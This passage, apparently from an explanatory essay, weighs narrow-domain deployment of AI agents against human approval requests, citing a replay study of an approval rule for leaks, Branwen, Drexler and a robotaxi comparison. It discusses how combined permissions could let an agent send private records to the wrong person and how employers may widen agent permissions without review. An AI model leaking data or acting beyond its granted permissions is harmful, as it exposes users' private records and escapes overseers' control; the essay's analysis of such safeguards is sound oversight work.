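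The extra protection added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless sessions, bringing the total to 1,904. But all of the extra protection came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so a company that let its agents browse freely would lose it. A replay also doesn't show whether a person would have refused the request or how the agent would have responded to a refusal.

### The cost of a narrow domain

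A taxi service confined to one city can still sell complete journeys. But a general-purpose agent is sold on its ability to do whatever its user needs, so each restriction removes part of the product. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) compares designs by how much an agent may do and how independently it may do it. The paper describes agents that rank high on both measures as the industry's "theoretical high-value target." Syzov reports that Anthropic has admitted its training is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer, which are central to the company's case for selling agents to office workers.

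Asking for approval instead of narrowing the domain requires frequent human intervention. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, 770 of the harmless sessions had originally succeeded, but only 119 of those would have finished without a pause under their rule. The other 85 percent would have needed a person at least once.

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that restricted systems would not last, because an AI that only advises has to wait for a person. A competitor that lets its AI act will be faster, and a system that chooses its own actions can also learn more from them. The products of 2026 largely confirm the prediction that companies would sell AI that acts, but they do not show that such AI has to be able to act everywhere.

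Khlaaf defends narrow deployment on the grounds that nobody can assess a general-purpose system for every use. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers a commercial answer to Branwen, arguing that developers could provide very broad abilities as a collection of services, each with a bounded task. A company could use one model for purchasing, bookkeeping and customer service, with different permissions for each. This is easier for software than for vehicles, because an agent's permissions can change instantly, while a taxi has the same sensors and brakes in every district.

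Dividing work among restricted agents works least well when a job needs permissions that are split between them. If a passenger disputes a fare, an agent may need to read their record, check the payment and send an email. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent send private records to the wrong person. The company can pass the job between three restricted agents, which is slower and may lose information. Or it can give one agent all three permissions and rely on limits such as an approved list of recipients.

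Commercial pressure will probably favour the single agent. Waymo has also widened its domain, but it had to map streets and apply to the state for each extension. An employer can often widen an agent's domain by changing a setting, without having to show anyone that the agent is ready.
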